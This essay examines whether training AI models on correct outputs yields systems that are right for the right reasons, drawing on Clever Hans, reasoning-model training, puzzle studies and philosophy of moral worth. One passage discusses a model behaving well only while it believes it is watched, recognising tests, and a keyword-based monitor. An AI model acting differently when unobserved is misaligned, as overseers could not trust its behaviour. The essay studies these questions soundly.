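# Can Training on Correct Outputs Produce Systems That Are Right for the Right Reasons?

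## Right answers and the reasons behind them

A system can give the right answer for a reason that has nothing to do with why the answer is right. This matters for artificial intelligence because most training depends only on a model's outputs. A person or a program judges the outputs, and training then strengthens whatever inside the model produced the ones that passed. Outcome-based selection is any process, in a machine or elsewhere, that keeps what led to a correct result without checking how it led there. Process-based selection also judges the steps or reasons along the way. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether outcome-based selection can produce systems whose answers depend on what makes them correct, or whether it tends to produce systems that exploit simple cues that happen to agree with the right answer. Psychologists in Berlin faced a small version of this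 problem in 1904, when they examined a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent years trying to educate him. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof to questions about sums, fractions, dates, spelling and musical chords. He also answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals from the trainer. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then investigated more closely. *Clever Hans* (1911), by his co-worker Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that showed how Hans got his answers.

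Pfungst reasoned that a horse who could really calculate would do just as well when nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody but Hans could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers.

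So the horse was getting the answer from the questioner, and the next step was to find out how. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he certainly could not. Smaller blinders had given much less clear results, because in about a third of the trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Other observers had relied on loose tests like these and concluded that he needed no visual signs.

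Pfungst spotted the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped after a reaction time that Pfungst estimated at about a third of a second. The questioners didn't know they were making these movements. Pfungst then made them on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14.

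How Hans learned to do this bears most directly on AI training. Pfungst judged that von Osten was not a fraud. Von Osten set out wooden pins and balls, spoke the number words, and gave Hans a bit of bread or carrot when he tapped the right number. The pins, balls and words changed from lesson to lesson, and only the movement of von Osten's body at the last tap stayed the same. Hans was rewarded for stopping at the right number, however he did it, and he could do it by watching von Osten. More lessons of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because von Osten always knew the answers.

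### What selection checks

AI developers use several forms of outcome-based selection, and they differ in what exactly gets judged.

In supervised learning, developers give a system inputs paired with correct outputs. They compare the system's own outputs with the correct ones and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until the two are close. Developers can also include worked steps in the material to imitate, but then much depends on how they chose the steps. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe one common method in which a language model writes many solutions and developers keep those whose final answers pass a formal check, whatever the steps contain. Other developers have paid people to judge each step, which is process-based selection.

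Reinforcement learning lets the system produce its own attempts and rewards the good ones. Many current "reasoning models" are trained with a version called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1. Given a problem $x$, the model writes a chain of thought $z$ (the text that comes before the final answer) and then an answer $a$. A program computes a reward $R(x, a)$, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. This changes the probability of the whole text, $z$ and $a$ together, but the program doesn't check $z$. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that R1's training also spreads the reward evenly over the text, so a mistake in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that led to the correct answer. Over many attempts, mistakes that tend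 to spoil the answer will become less likely, but there is no such pressure against mistakes that don't affect it.

Picking the best of several samples usually happens when people use the model, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model answers the same question many times, and a selection rule chooses among the answers. One simple rule takes the most common answer. This checks agreement, not correctness, so if most of the samples rely on the same shortcut, the rule selects the answer that shortcut produces. A stricter rule passes each answer to an external verifier. Once developers train the model on the selected samples, the method becomes one of the forms of training above.

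Natural selection is the oldest case, and no one judges the results. A heritable trait spreads if animals that carry it leave more offspring, however it helps them. A bird that avoids everything with yellow and black stripes will escape wasps about as well as a bird with a finer way of recognising insects that sting. The first bird also passes up harmless hoverflies, but losing those meals may have too small an effect to matter.

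### Three meanings of "the reason"

Whether a system was right for the right reason is at least three different questions, and the evidence on each is different.

"The reason" can mean the feature of the situation that the internal processing depends on. For Hans, this was the movement of the questioner's head. To find such a feature, an experimenter has to change one thing, hold the rest constant, and see whether the output changes, as Pfungst did.

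A model's "reasons" can also mean the reasoning it writes out. Von Osten supplied an account of this kind for Hans, claiming that the horse silently pronounced the numbers from one to five and tapped along with each. The account was coherent and fitted the taps, but it was false. A model's chain of thought is more interesting as evidence because the model produces it itself, but researchers still have to show that the text describes the processing that produced the answer.

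"Reason" can also mean the motive or value behind an action. Pfungst concluded that food was the only effective motive for Hans. This is independent of his finding about the head movement, since a horse that really could add might still have done so only for food.

All three can come up in a single response. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a letter that will trick an elderly relative into signing away a house, and the model declines. The feature that caused the refusal may be the deception, or merely the word "trick". The written reasoning may discuss the relative's interests. The motive, if a language model has motives, which people dispute, may be something like concern for the relative, or a general tendency to do whatever earlier raters approved of. Being right in one of these senses doesn't guarantee being right in the others. A model might respond to exactly the right feature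 while its written reasoning has no effect on the response, and even an impeccable written argument may have had no influence on what the model did.

### Two ways of being right

A response is appropriate when it fits what the situation calls for, whether the standard is truth, logic, morality or social norms. Processing is appropriateness-sensitive when its output depends on the features that make a response appropriate, and so changes when they change. A heuristic is a simple rule that relies on a cue correlated with the right answer and fails when the correlation breaks. The last two definitions concern which features determine the output, not the system's written reasoning or motives.

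Hans shows why sensitivity needs a careful definition. In an ordinary lesson, his taps changed when the sum changed, because a different sum made the questioner jerk his head at a different moment. Varying the sum therefore couldn't test whether Hans was calculating. Testers exposed the heuristic by varying the number on the card while preventing it from affecting the questioner's movements.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent example. It tested AI models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models received the colours as number codes and had to state their rule as well as give the answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's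 Claude Sonnet 4 instead stated a rule that took the least frequent code numbers, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the correct answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour code, and removed the first two. This also fitted every example, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

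Across 480 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid about 76% of the time and human participants 73%, but about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw pictures while o3 had only number codes, and nobody has tested whether people would also rely on the codes if they had nothing else. About a fifth of the human rules were also impossible to classify. A stated rule is written reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence of the feature that produced the answer, although the answers matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined. When the same models received the puzzles as images, accuracy instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. It stated that rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% right.

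These models are from 2025. In a follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models whose parameters anyone can download. They wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a rule that worked by luck would have more chances to fail. The best model got about 63% of single grids right, but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If it had either known a puzzle's rule and applied it without error, or lacked the rule and got every grid wrong, it would have scored about 63% on both measures. The gap suggests either rules that hold for only some grids or mistakes in applying correct rules, which can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

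### The dispute over reasoning models

AI systems have still solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. There is no readable version, and according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt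 at one passed 250,000 pages.

A proof is a special kind of output because checking it means checking an argument, not just a final answer. Checkers can establish that the argument is valid, but this doesn't show what happened inside the model as it found the argument. That was already in dispute when Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* surveyed the field in July 2026.

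Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a co-author of the 2025 puzzle study, told Quanta that training models to write a chain of thought improves their answers. But she said the text need not faithfully reflect what happens inside the model, and much of it is so useless that it can be removed. How much this matters, she said, depends on the use. Biologists, for example, rely on AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, without knowing what associations it uses. But for research, and for trust more generally, she said, "you want the right answer for the right reason".

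Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts that the models work but thinks people have misdescribed why. His working hypothesis is that they do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought adds text to the model's context that makes a good answer more likely to follow, and it hardly matters whether that text makes sense to a reader. His group found that models trained on irrelevant written steps could do as well as models trained on correct ones. He would base trust on verifying the solution and give the written steps no weight.

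Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects most of this. He told Quanta that the model behind the Erdős result "is reasoning like a human would", and that the findings in a well-known critical paper from Apple reflected a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete. He also finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than what might lie behind it. He invites doubters to read the chain of thought, but OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, and it keeps the raw text private.

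The three are partly talking about different things. Kambhampati's evidence is mainly about written reasoning, and much of it comes from small models trained on mazes and similar tasks, so it may not carry over to the largest systems. Even if it does, it doesn't show which features a model uses to reach its answer, since a model could write nonsense and still compute the answer from the right features. "Approximate retrieval" is a claim about that internal processing, but Kambhampati offers it as a hypothesis. Bubeck's best evidence is the proofs. They count against the cruder kinds of shortcut, because nobody had an answer to the Erdős problem for a model to copy. But they don't show which features the processing depends on in other tasks, and they have no bearing on motive.

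That is perhaps acceptable in mathematics, because a proof-checker can verify a proof regardless of what produced it. Most of what people ask of AI models has no such checker. Someone who takes medical advice from a model and can't judge it independently has little evidence that it is sound except how often the model was right before.

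## What makes a response right for the right reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant used the example to distinguish doing what duty requires from doing it because duty requires it. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but few people would praise him for it.

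His act lacks moral worth, which philosophers usually define as the extent to which someone deserves praise for doing the right thing. To decide when people deserve praise, philosophers have had to work out what acting for the right reason adds to doing the right thing. Much of that work applies to AI systems, even if no AI system can deserve praise.

### The features that make an act right

Nomy Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* (2002) that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it in response to the features that make it right. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only for profit is not responding to those features, because profit isn't what makes fair prices right.

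On this account, wanting to do the right thing is not enough. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would very much like to kill Tamara, but doesn't, because she is Jewish and he sincerely wants to do the right thing. His conclusion is correct, but he has responded to her ethnicity, which is morally irrelevant. His principle works as a heuristic that gives the right answer about Tamara but the wrong one about most other people.

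Arpaly also thinks that people can deserve praise without wanting to do the right thing, and she uses Huckleberry Finn as an example. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner and therefore wrong. He resolves to turn Jim in and then finds that he can't. Arpaly thinks whether he deserves praise depends on what stopped him. If it was a primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people fond of animals with big eyes, he wasn't acting for a reason at all. But she prefers a reading in which Huck, after talking and travelling with Jim, has come to perceive him as a person like himself, without ever concluding that he is one. On that reading, Huck is reluctant to turn Jim in because he is responding to Jim's personhood, which is what makes helping him right.

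Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a version of this idea called the coincident reasons thesis. It holds that an act has moral worth when the reasons that moved the agent are the reasons that justify the act. Applying the thesis requires knowing which reasons justify an act, and moral theories disagree about that. Markovits argues that her account has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism. If acts are right only because they produce the most happiness overall, hardly anyone has ever acted for the right reason.

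Deciding what counts as a right reason is not much of a problem in arithmetic, since everyone agrees that a sum depends on the numbers being added. But even if researchers discovered exactly which features a chatbot's moral advice depends on, people with different moral views could still disagree about whether those were the right ones.

### Grasping the reason as a reason

Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, argues that Huck's act has no moral worth because he does the right thing by accident. Both sides agree that an act has no moral worth if the agent did right merely by accident. Johnson King claims that people do something of a certain kind by accident if they have no idea that their act is of that kind. Arpaly insists that Huck has no belief, even an unconscious one, that he is acting rightly, so by Johnson King's claim he acts rightly by accident.

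Johnson King supports the second step with examples, including one in which a dancer improvises movements that happen to spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore, a code she doesn't know. She chose the movements that make the dance a rendition of the poem, but she still performs the poem by accident. A defender of Arpaly could object that the movements spell out the poem only because of a code the dancer doesn't know, whereas Jim's personhood makes it right to help him without any such background. Johnson King replies that background matters in both cases. If Jim were a serial killer on the run, he would still be a person, but helping him escape would be wrong.

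That is a good reply, but the cases differ. Whatever the dancer likes about her movements has nothing to do with Gray's poem, while Jim's personhood matters morally and is also what moves Huck. In one ordinary sense, then, it is no coincidence that Huck does the right thing. Johnson King does establish that Huck isn't trying to act rightly, at least as Arpaly describes him. Johnson King thinks moral worth requires trying to act rightly, though she agrees that there is something else to praise in Huck. Ron is a hard case for her view because he tries to act rightly and succeeds.

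Responding to what matters and recognising it as a reason are separate abilities, and an agent could have either without the other. Huck responds to what matters without recognising it as a reason. Ron thinks constantly about right and wrong but is badly mistaken about what they depend on.

### Would the agent have done it anyway?

Kant complained that a non-moral motive leads to right acts only occasionally and often leads to wrong ones. This suggests testing whether an act is counterfactually robust, meaning that the agent would still have done it had the circumstances been different. The test ignores what the agent is thinking. The shopkeeper seems to fail it, because he would presumably overcharge the child if it wouldn't damage his reputation.

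Arpaly shows that an agent could pass this test while acting for a bad reason. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit reliably lead to right acts. The shopkeeper's prices would stay fair whatever happened to his trade, but he would still care only about the money. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a great novel. Even if scandalous books were reliably good, this reader would not be responding to their quality.

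A person can also act for good reasons even if she would have acted differently in slightly different circumstances. Markovits describes a dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers, but who would have saved her dog instead if it had been in danger too. It seems wrong to withhold praise for the rescue on that basis, since the dog was safe.

In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Isserow (2019) explains why such hypothetical facts sometimes seem to matter and sometimes don't. Suppose a woman dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It doesn't count against her if she wouldn't have dived in for a Great Dane, but it does if she wouldn't have dived in without an audience. According to Isserow, her need for an audience matters only because it reveals that her actual motive was to win applause.

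Isserow replaces robustness with two requirements. The agent must care, for its own sake, about the act's rightness or about the features that make it right, and must bring the act about competently. She imagines Cara, who wants to do her duty but doesn't know whether it includes giving to famine relief, and flips a coin to decide. If the coin flip gives the right answer, Cara has met the first requirement but not the second. Isserow takes competence to mean little more than having justified beliefs about what one is doing, so a competent agent can still get a very similar case wrong.

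On Johnson King's account, the shopkeeper's act also has no moral worth, but for a different reason. However dependable his prices are, he isn't trying to act rightly. The dog-lover's act does have moral worth if she was trying to do the right thing, whatever she would have done for the dog. In *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, Sorensen takes the more moderate position that what people would have done affects how much praise they deserve, but less than what they did.

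Isserow and Johnson King make a good case that praise doesn't require robustness, but trust is different. Isserow distinguishes the moral worth of a single act from virtue, which belongs to a person's character. She thinks virtue plausibly does require robustness. People who rely on an AI system care mostly about what it will do next, so virtue is the closer comparison. The dog-lover may deserve full credit for saving the strangers, but anyone hiring a lifeguard would want to know that he wouldn't have saved them if his dog had needed him at the same time.

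A good record isn't enough for trust either, because it covers only the circumstances that have come up. Arpaly gives the example of Steve, a teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. His attendance suggests devotion to his students, but it could also come from a blind work ethic, in which case he would turn up just as faithfully to manage children working in an unsafe fireworks factory. More years in the classroom wouldn't show which explanation is right, even though the two lead to opposite predictions about the factory.

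### Competence

An agent can act for the reason that makes an action right and still be right only by luck. *Moral Worth and Skillful Action* (Horst, 2023) describes Bobby, a chess player who captures a bishop whenever he gets the chance. In one game, the chance to capture the bishop makes this the right move, and it is also why Bobby makes it. But he would have captured the bishop just as readily if doing so had exposed him to checkmate, because he has no idea how much weight to give the capture.

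Errol Lord's *On The Intellectual Conditions for Responsibility* (2017) gives an account that can exclude Bobby. Lord agrees that credit depends on acting for the right reasons, but he explains acting for them as a form of know-how. According to Horst, Lord takes musical and linguistic competence as his models. A fluent speaker usually can't state the rules for using a word, but nobody thinks she keeps using it correctly by luck. Lord rejects accounts that require agents to apply normative concepts, such as the concept of a reason, whenever they act for a reason, because he thinks such accounts demand too much intellectual work. If Lord is right, Huck can deserve credit without believing that he is acting rightly, as long as he has and uses the relevant know-how.

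This is a stronger notion of competence than Isserow's, because a skilled agent tends to get similar cases right too. Horst doubts that skill is the right model for morality and argues that moral credit comes from exercising virtue instead. But he agrees that Bobby's case shows a gap in any account that requires only that the agent respond to the right feature.

Epistemologists have found the same gap in belief. Axtell's *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* introduces the subject with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates points out that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. If travellers hired guides solely by whether the guides got them to Larissa, they would hire both.

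Being right for the right reason depends partly on which reason a belief is based on. Epistemologists call the relation between a belief and the reason someone holds it the basing relation. In *Basing Is Conjuring*, Neta describes So-Hyun, who sees a hairless dog and remembers that dogs with that look are typically Chinese Cresteds. At the same moment, her friend Adede calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun now has two good reasons to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested, and we can't tell from the belief alone which one she is relying on.

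Evans, in *The problem of the basing relation*, develops a theory from the observation that people keep or give up a belief along with its basis. If So-Hyun is relying only on Adede, she should be inclined to give up the belief when she learns that Adede was guessing. The basis can therefore be found by experiment, by removing one reason at a time and checking whether she keeps the belief. The method is less informative if she is relying on both reasons, since either could support the belief without the other.

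Even a belief with a good basis can come from bad reasoning. In an example from the philosopher John Turri, two people know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. One reasons validly, while the other follows a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. That rule would also have let him conclude from the same evidence that the Spurs will lose.

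Lord and Sylvan argue in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)* that believing something for a good reason is an achievement, which involves more than having a reason that happens to be good. In *The Place of Reasons in Epistemology*, Sylvan and Sosa trace proper basing to competence.

Ernest Sosa illustrates competence with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. The shot is both accurate and adroit, but the archer's skill doesn't explain why it hit. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it is accurate because it is adroit, and he treats knowledge as apt belief, or belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

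On Sosa's view, an archer's shot that hits the target through skill is apt even if a gust could easily have ruined it. Isserow's account of moral worth is similar, since both views depend on what actually explains the success, not on how easily the agent could have failed.

### What selection on outputs could produce

These accounts suggest four things that being right for the right reason might require: dependence on the right features, robustness, the exercise of a competence, and a grasp of the reason as a reason. Outcome-based selection could in principle produce some of these much more directly than others.

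Training on correct outputs can make a system depend on the right features, because that dependence affects its outputs. The training cases have to include some in which a system relying on a substitute for the right feature gives wrong answers. But during training, even a perfect checker can't separate being correct from being approved by the checker. An inspector who pays a shopkeeper for every fair price makes fairness profitable, which creates a small version of Arpaly's invisible hand. A system trained this way doesn't have to end up caring about approval, since selection can strengthen a process that has no representation of the checker, but correct outputs alone can't rule out that it does.

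Robustness is easier to select for, since it consists entirely of giving correct outputs in many circumstances. Developers can widen the range of cases and keep only what succeeds in all of them. But they can't select directly for success in circumstances they never sample, and a system might succeed across the sampled range by combining many narrow rules that each work for some cases.

Selection on results can also build competence. Archers learn partly by seeing where their arrows land. A lucky pair of gusts is unlikely to happen again, so over many shots, repeating what they did before a hit will favour good technique over flukes. But the resulting competence may not be the intended one, as Clever Hans showed. A single correct answer is also poor evidence of competence, because even a competent system can get a particular answer right by luck, as the archer did with the two gusts.

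Training that selects for correct outputs could favour a grasp of reasons if that grasp improves the outputs. For example, someone who is trying to act rightly has a motive to check whether a fugitive is dangerous before helping him, while someone who simply responds to people in trouble may not. If grasping reasons makes no difference to any output, selection could produce it only as a by-product of something else. A system's own testimony is weak evidence that it grasps reasons, because "I did it because it was right" is also an output, and training can reward that sentence even if the system doesn't grasp the reasons.

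It is also unclear how often grasp is necessary. Lord's view seems more plausible for most everyday tasks, where people rely on fluent speakers and good drivers who couldn't explain what they do. Johnson King's requirement is more attractive for unusual cases, where the features that normally determine the right response no longer do.

### Can an AI system act from a principle?

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, July 2026) addresses this question as part of a larger argument that an AI system without conscious experience could in principle count as a person in John Rawls's political philosophy. One of Rawls's conditions for personhood is the capacity to act from principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who respect fair terms only while it suits them and would defect if the balance of power shifted.

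One objection is that behaviour may be the only evidence available about a non-conscious system, and that behaviour alone can't distinguish acting for the right reasons from mere compliance. One reply is that Rawls feared the strategic citizen would be unreliable, not that they would lack heartfelt feeling. On this reading, acting from a principle means, for Rawls's purposes, being disposed to follow it across the full range of political circumstances, including those in which breaking it would be advantageous. An AI system could have such a disposition without feeling anything. This reply doesn't address older doubts, from philosophers writing about rule-following and from Noam Chomsky, about whether a mechanism can respond to what is appropriate at all.

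They also think it unfair to demand proof of an AI system's motives when nobody can prove people's motives. Kant held that people can never be certain they have acted from duty. An AI system is in some ways easier to examine than a person. Testers could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it applies the same principles even when those principles work against it. Researchers can also alter a model's internal states to find out which considerations affect its conclusions.

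Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that current systems have the capacities that personhood requires. They doubt that a transformer, the type of neural network in current language models, could ever have these capacities on its own, and expect that designers would have to build them in deliberately. But they regard current models' ability to identify what matters morally in new cases, and to apply principles to those cases, as a partial step towards the capacity to act from principles.

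The shopkeeper in Arpaly's invisible-hand world is a serious difficulty for the paper's reply, because he too behaves reliably. One possible answer is that he would fail as soon as testers put him somewhere that cheating is profitable. But a system might follow the principles only because it assumes that someone is always checking. It would then behave well even when cheating appeared advantageous, for as long as it kept that assumption. To expose it, testers would have to convince it that nobody was watching, which is hard to do in a test. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently, but sets this complication aside.

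A similar problem arises with their suggestion that a separate monitor could help fill the role that conscious motives play in people, by blocking any proposed action that breaks the rules. With a good enough monitor, the whole system might be extremely reliable even if the model inside it proposed something unjust every day. The model and the monitor could be counted together as the agent, much as a person's conscience may veto a selfish impulse, and this would suit Rawls's purpose of describing citizens whose cooperation lasts. But if the monitor blocked unjust proposals by recognising certain words, the combined system would be no more responsive to justice than Ron is to the wrongness of killing. Their suggestion of examining internal states is more promising here, because it could reveal what the monitor is responding to.

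## Whether a trained mechanism can respond to appropriateness

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that any mechanism could respond to what is appropriate. If they are right, no kind of training, including outcome-based selection, could produce processing that is sensitive to appropriateness. Their argument starts from a test that René Descartes proposed in 1637.

### Descartes, Chomsky and Skinner

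In the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes asked how anyone could tell a person from a machine built to look and act like one. He thought a machine might speak when touched, for instance by crying out that it was hurt. But he thought it could never give a fitting reply to whatever people said to it, which even the least intelligent people can do. He took this ability as the sign of an immaterial mind because he thought physical parts pushing on one another couldn't explain it.

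Noam Chomsky kept Descartes's observation about speech but dropped the immaterial mind. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, lists three features of ordinary speech that Chomsky took from Descartes and his followers. Speech is unbounded, since people can produce endless new sentences. It is stimulus-free, since a situation may prompt a remark but doesn't determine what the speaker says. It is appropriate, since other people recognise the remark as fitting and might have said something similar themselves. Chomsky thinks computation can explain the unboundedness, because a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many sentences. But he thinks people may never solve the mystery of how speakers come to say something fitting. In 1975 he wrote that speech is connected to situations only by the "obscure relation of appropriateness".

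Chomsky had argued against stimulus control in 1959, when he reviewed *Verbal Behavior* by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner wanted to explain speech, like the behaviour of rats and pigeons, as responses controlled by stimuli. On this view, someone who says "red" on seeing a red chair is responding to its redness, and someone who says "chair" is responding to some other property. Chomsky objected that Skinner could name the stimulus only after hearing the response. A visitor looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or might just as easily say that it hangs too low or clashes with the wallpaper. Skinner could always find a property of the painting to match the remark, but couldn't have predicted which remark the visitor would make.

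### Carchidi's argument about language models

Carchidi applies these ideas to language models. A model produces an output whenever it receives an input, and it stays silent or starts a conversation only if someone has programmed it to. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings so that replies meet users' expectations. Carchidi calls the result functional appropriateness, meaning outputs fit the situation only in that they serve goals people have set.

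*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (Carchidi, 2026) extends the argument to agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Carchidi concludes that agents' posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, were responses to identifiable inputs, even when the agents seemed to act on their own initiative. The agents discussed forming unions and founding a religion called Crustafarianism, but people had to register them and direct them to post, and the platform then prompted them at intervals to take part.

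The argument seems to have three premises and a conclusion:

1. A response is appropriate in the full sense only if the situation doesn't cause it.
2. Human speech meets this condition, because nobody can identify stimuli that cause it.
3. Identifiable inputs cause everything that a language model produces.
4. Therefore, a language model's outputs are never appropriate in the full sense, however well they fit.

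### Does failing to find a cause show that there is none?

Chomsky's objection is a good one against Skinner, who wanted to explain speech without appealing to what goes on inside the speaker. It shows that a painting alone doesn't determine what a visitor says about it. But the painting together with the visitor's memories, mood and opinion of the host might. The remark could have a cause even if nobody can predict it, as with the path of a falling leaf.

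Carchidi anticipates this comparison, arguing that speech differs from a leaf's path because it fits the situation, and that pointing to complicated causes in the brain doesn't explain the fit. That is true, but denying that there are causes doesn't explain it either. Suppose a woman mentions that her father has died, and a friend offers condolences. If she had said that he had remarried, the friend would have said something else. If her words had no influence on the reply, it would be fitting only by coincidence.

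Carchidi's 2024 article accepts that situations "elicit" speech without causing it. But if a different situation would have elicited a different remark, then the remark depends on the situation in the way that appropriateness-sensitive processing requires. The 2026 paper also accepts that ordinary speech can be explained scientifically, though perhaps not in a way that fits current ideas of causation. So the premise about human speech is only that nobody has found its causes yet, which is much weaker than the claim that it has none.

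### Can a caused response be a response to reasons?

Carchidi is wary of treating reasons as causes, because "cause" may then come to mean whatever accounts for intentional behaviour. But in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a well-known argument that reasons have to be causes. He pointed out that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A juror might believe the evidence of guilt but vote to convict because he wants to go home. Another juror with the same belief might convict because of the evidence. The obvious difference is that the evidence led only the second juror to convict.

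Davidson later recognised that acting for a reason takes more than being caused to act by it. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His reason for letting go caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers still disagree about how a reason must cause an action for someone to be acting for that reason.

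That is a serious gap in the causal view, but it doesn't help Carchidi's argument. It gives us a reason to ask, of people and machines alike, which causes produced a response and how they worked. Clever Hans's taps had the wrong cause. If the numbers on the card had caused them through counting, he would have been doing arithmetic, even though his taps would still have been caused.

### Do inputs control what a model says?

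A prompt does cause a model's reply, but Carchidi holds models to a different standard from the one Chomsky applied to Skinner. Chomsky demanded that Skinner predict what a speaker would say. Carchidi argues that we can identify the stimulus controlling a model without considering what the prompt is about, because the model will produce something regardless. That lets us predict that the model will reply, but not what it will say. Working out which features of a prompt led to a particular reply takes careful experiments, and without them an explanation can be as post hoc as Skinner's were.

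Someone with a copy of the model can run it and see what it produces, whereas nobody can rerun a person. That difference in what researchers can do doesn't show that human speech is uncaused.

People still differ from trained mechanisms in initiative, since they can keep quiet or change the subject without being asked. But initiative doesn't seem necessary for a fitting reply. An emergency operator speaks only when a call comes in and follows a protocol someone else wrote, yet she gives different instructions for a kitchen fire and a choking child. Her ability to walk out mid-shift isn't what makes her advice fit the emergency.

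Carchidi's discussion of mathematics suggests that his argument is about freedom. Carchidi considers OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture only functionally appropriate, and says this would be so even if the model's internal structures allowed it to know that the disproof was correct. So a model's answers could depend on exactly the features that make them right and still be only functionally appropriate in Carchidi's sense. If the argument succeeds, it shows that language models lack a kind of freedom that people seem to have, but it leaves open whether training can make a model's answers depend on what makes them correct.

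### The reply that language models explain creative speech

Some researchers think language models count against Chomsky's view. A published commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026) argues that language models are the first viable scientific models of creative language use. The models produce fluent replies that suit the situation, and they suggest concrete hypotheses about the mechanism. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) takes a similarly positive view of the models' abilities.

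The commentary's point counts strongly against Descartes's prediction that no machine could reply fittingly to whatever people said to it. Machines now do this every day, so Carchidi has to argue that their replies have the wrong kind of fit, which Descartes didn't need to do. But language models are still an incomplete explanation of creative speech. If nobody understands why a model works, it replaces a mystery in the brain with one in a computer, although the computer is much easier to experiment on.

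Some of those experiments count against a cruder objection, that a system trained on strings of words can learn only which words tend to follow which. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, compare this objection to the claim that people can represent only sounds because they learn language from sounds. In one kind of test, researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". "Cabinet" is closer to the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would prefer "is". OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, preferred the correct verb in all but a few such sentences.

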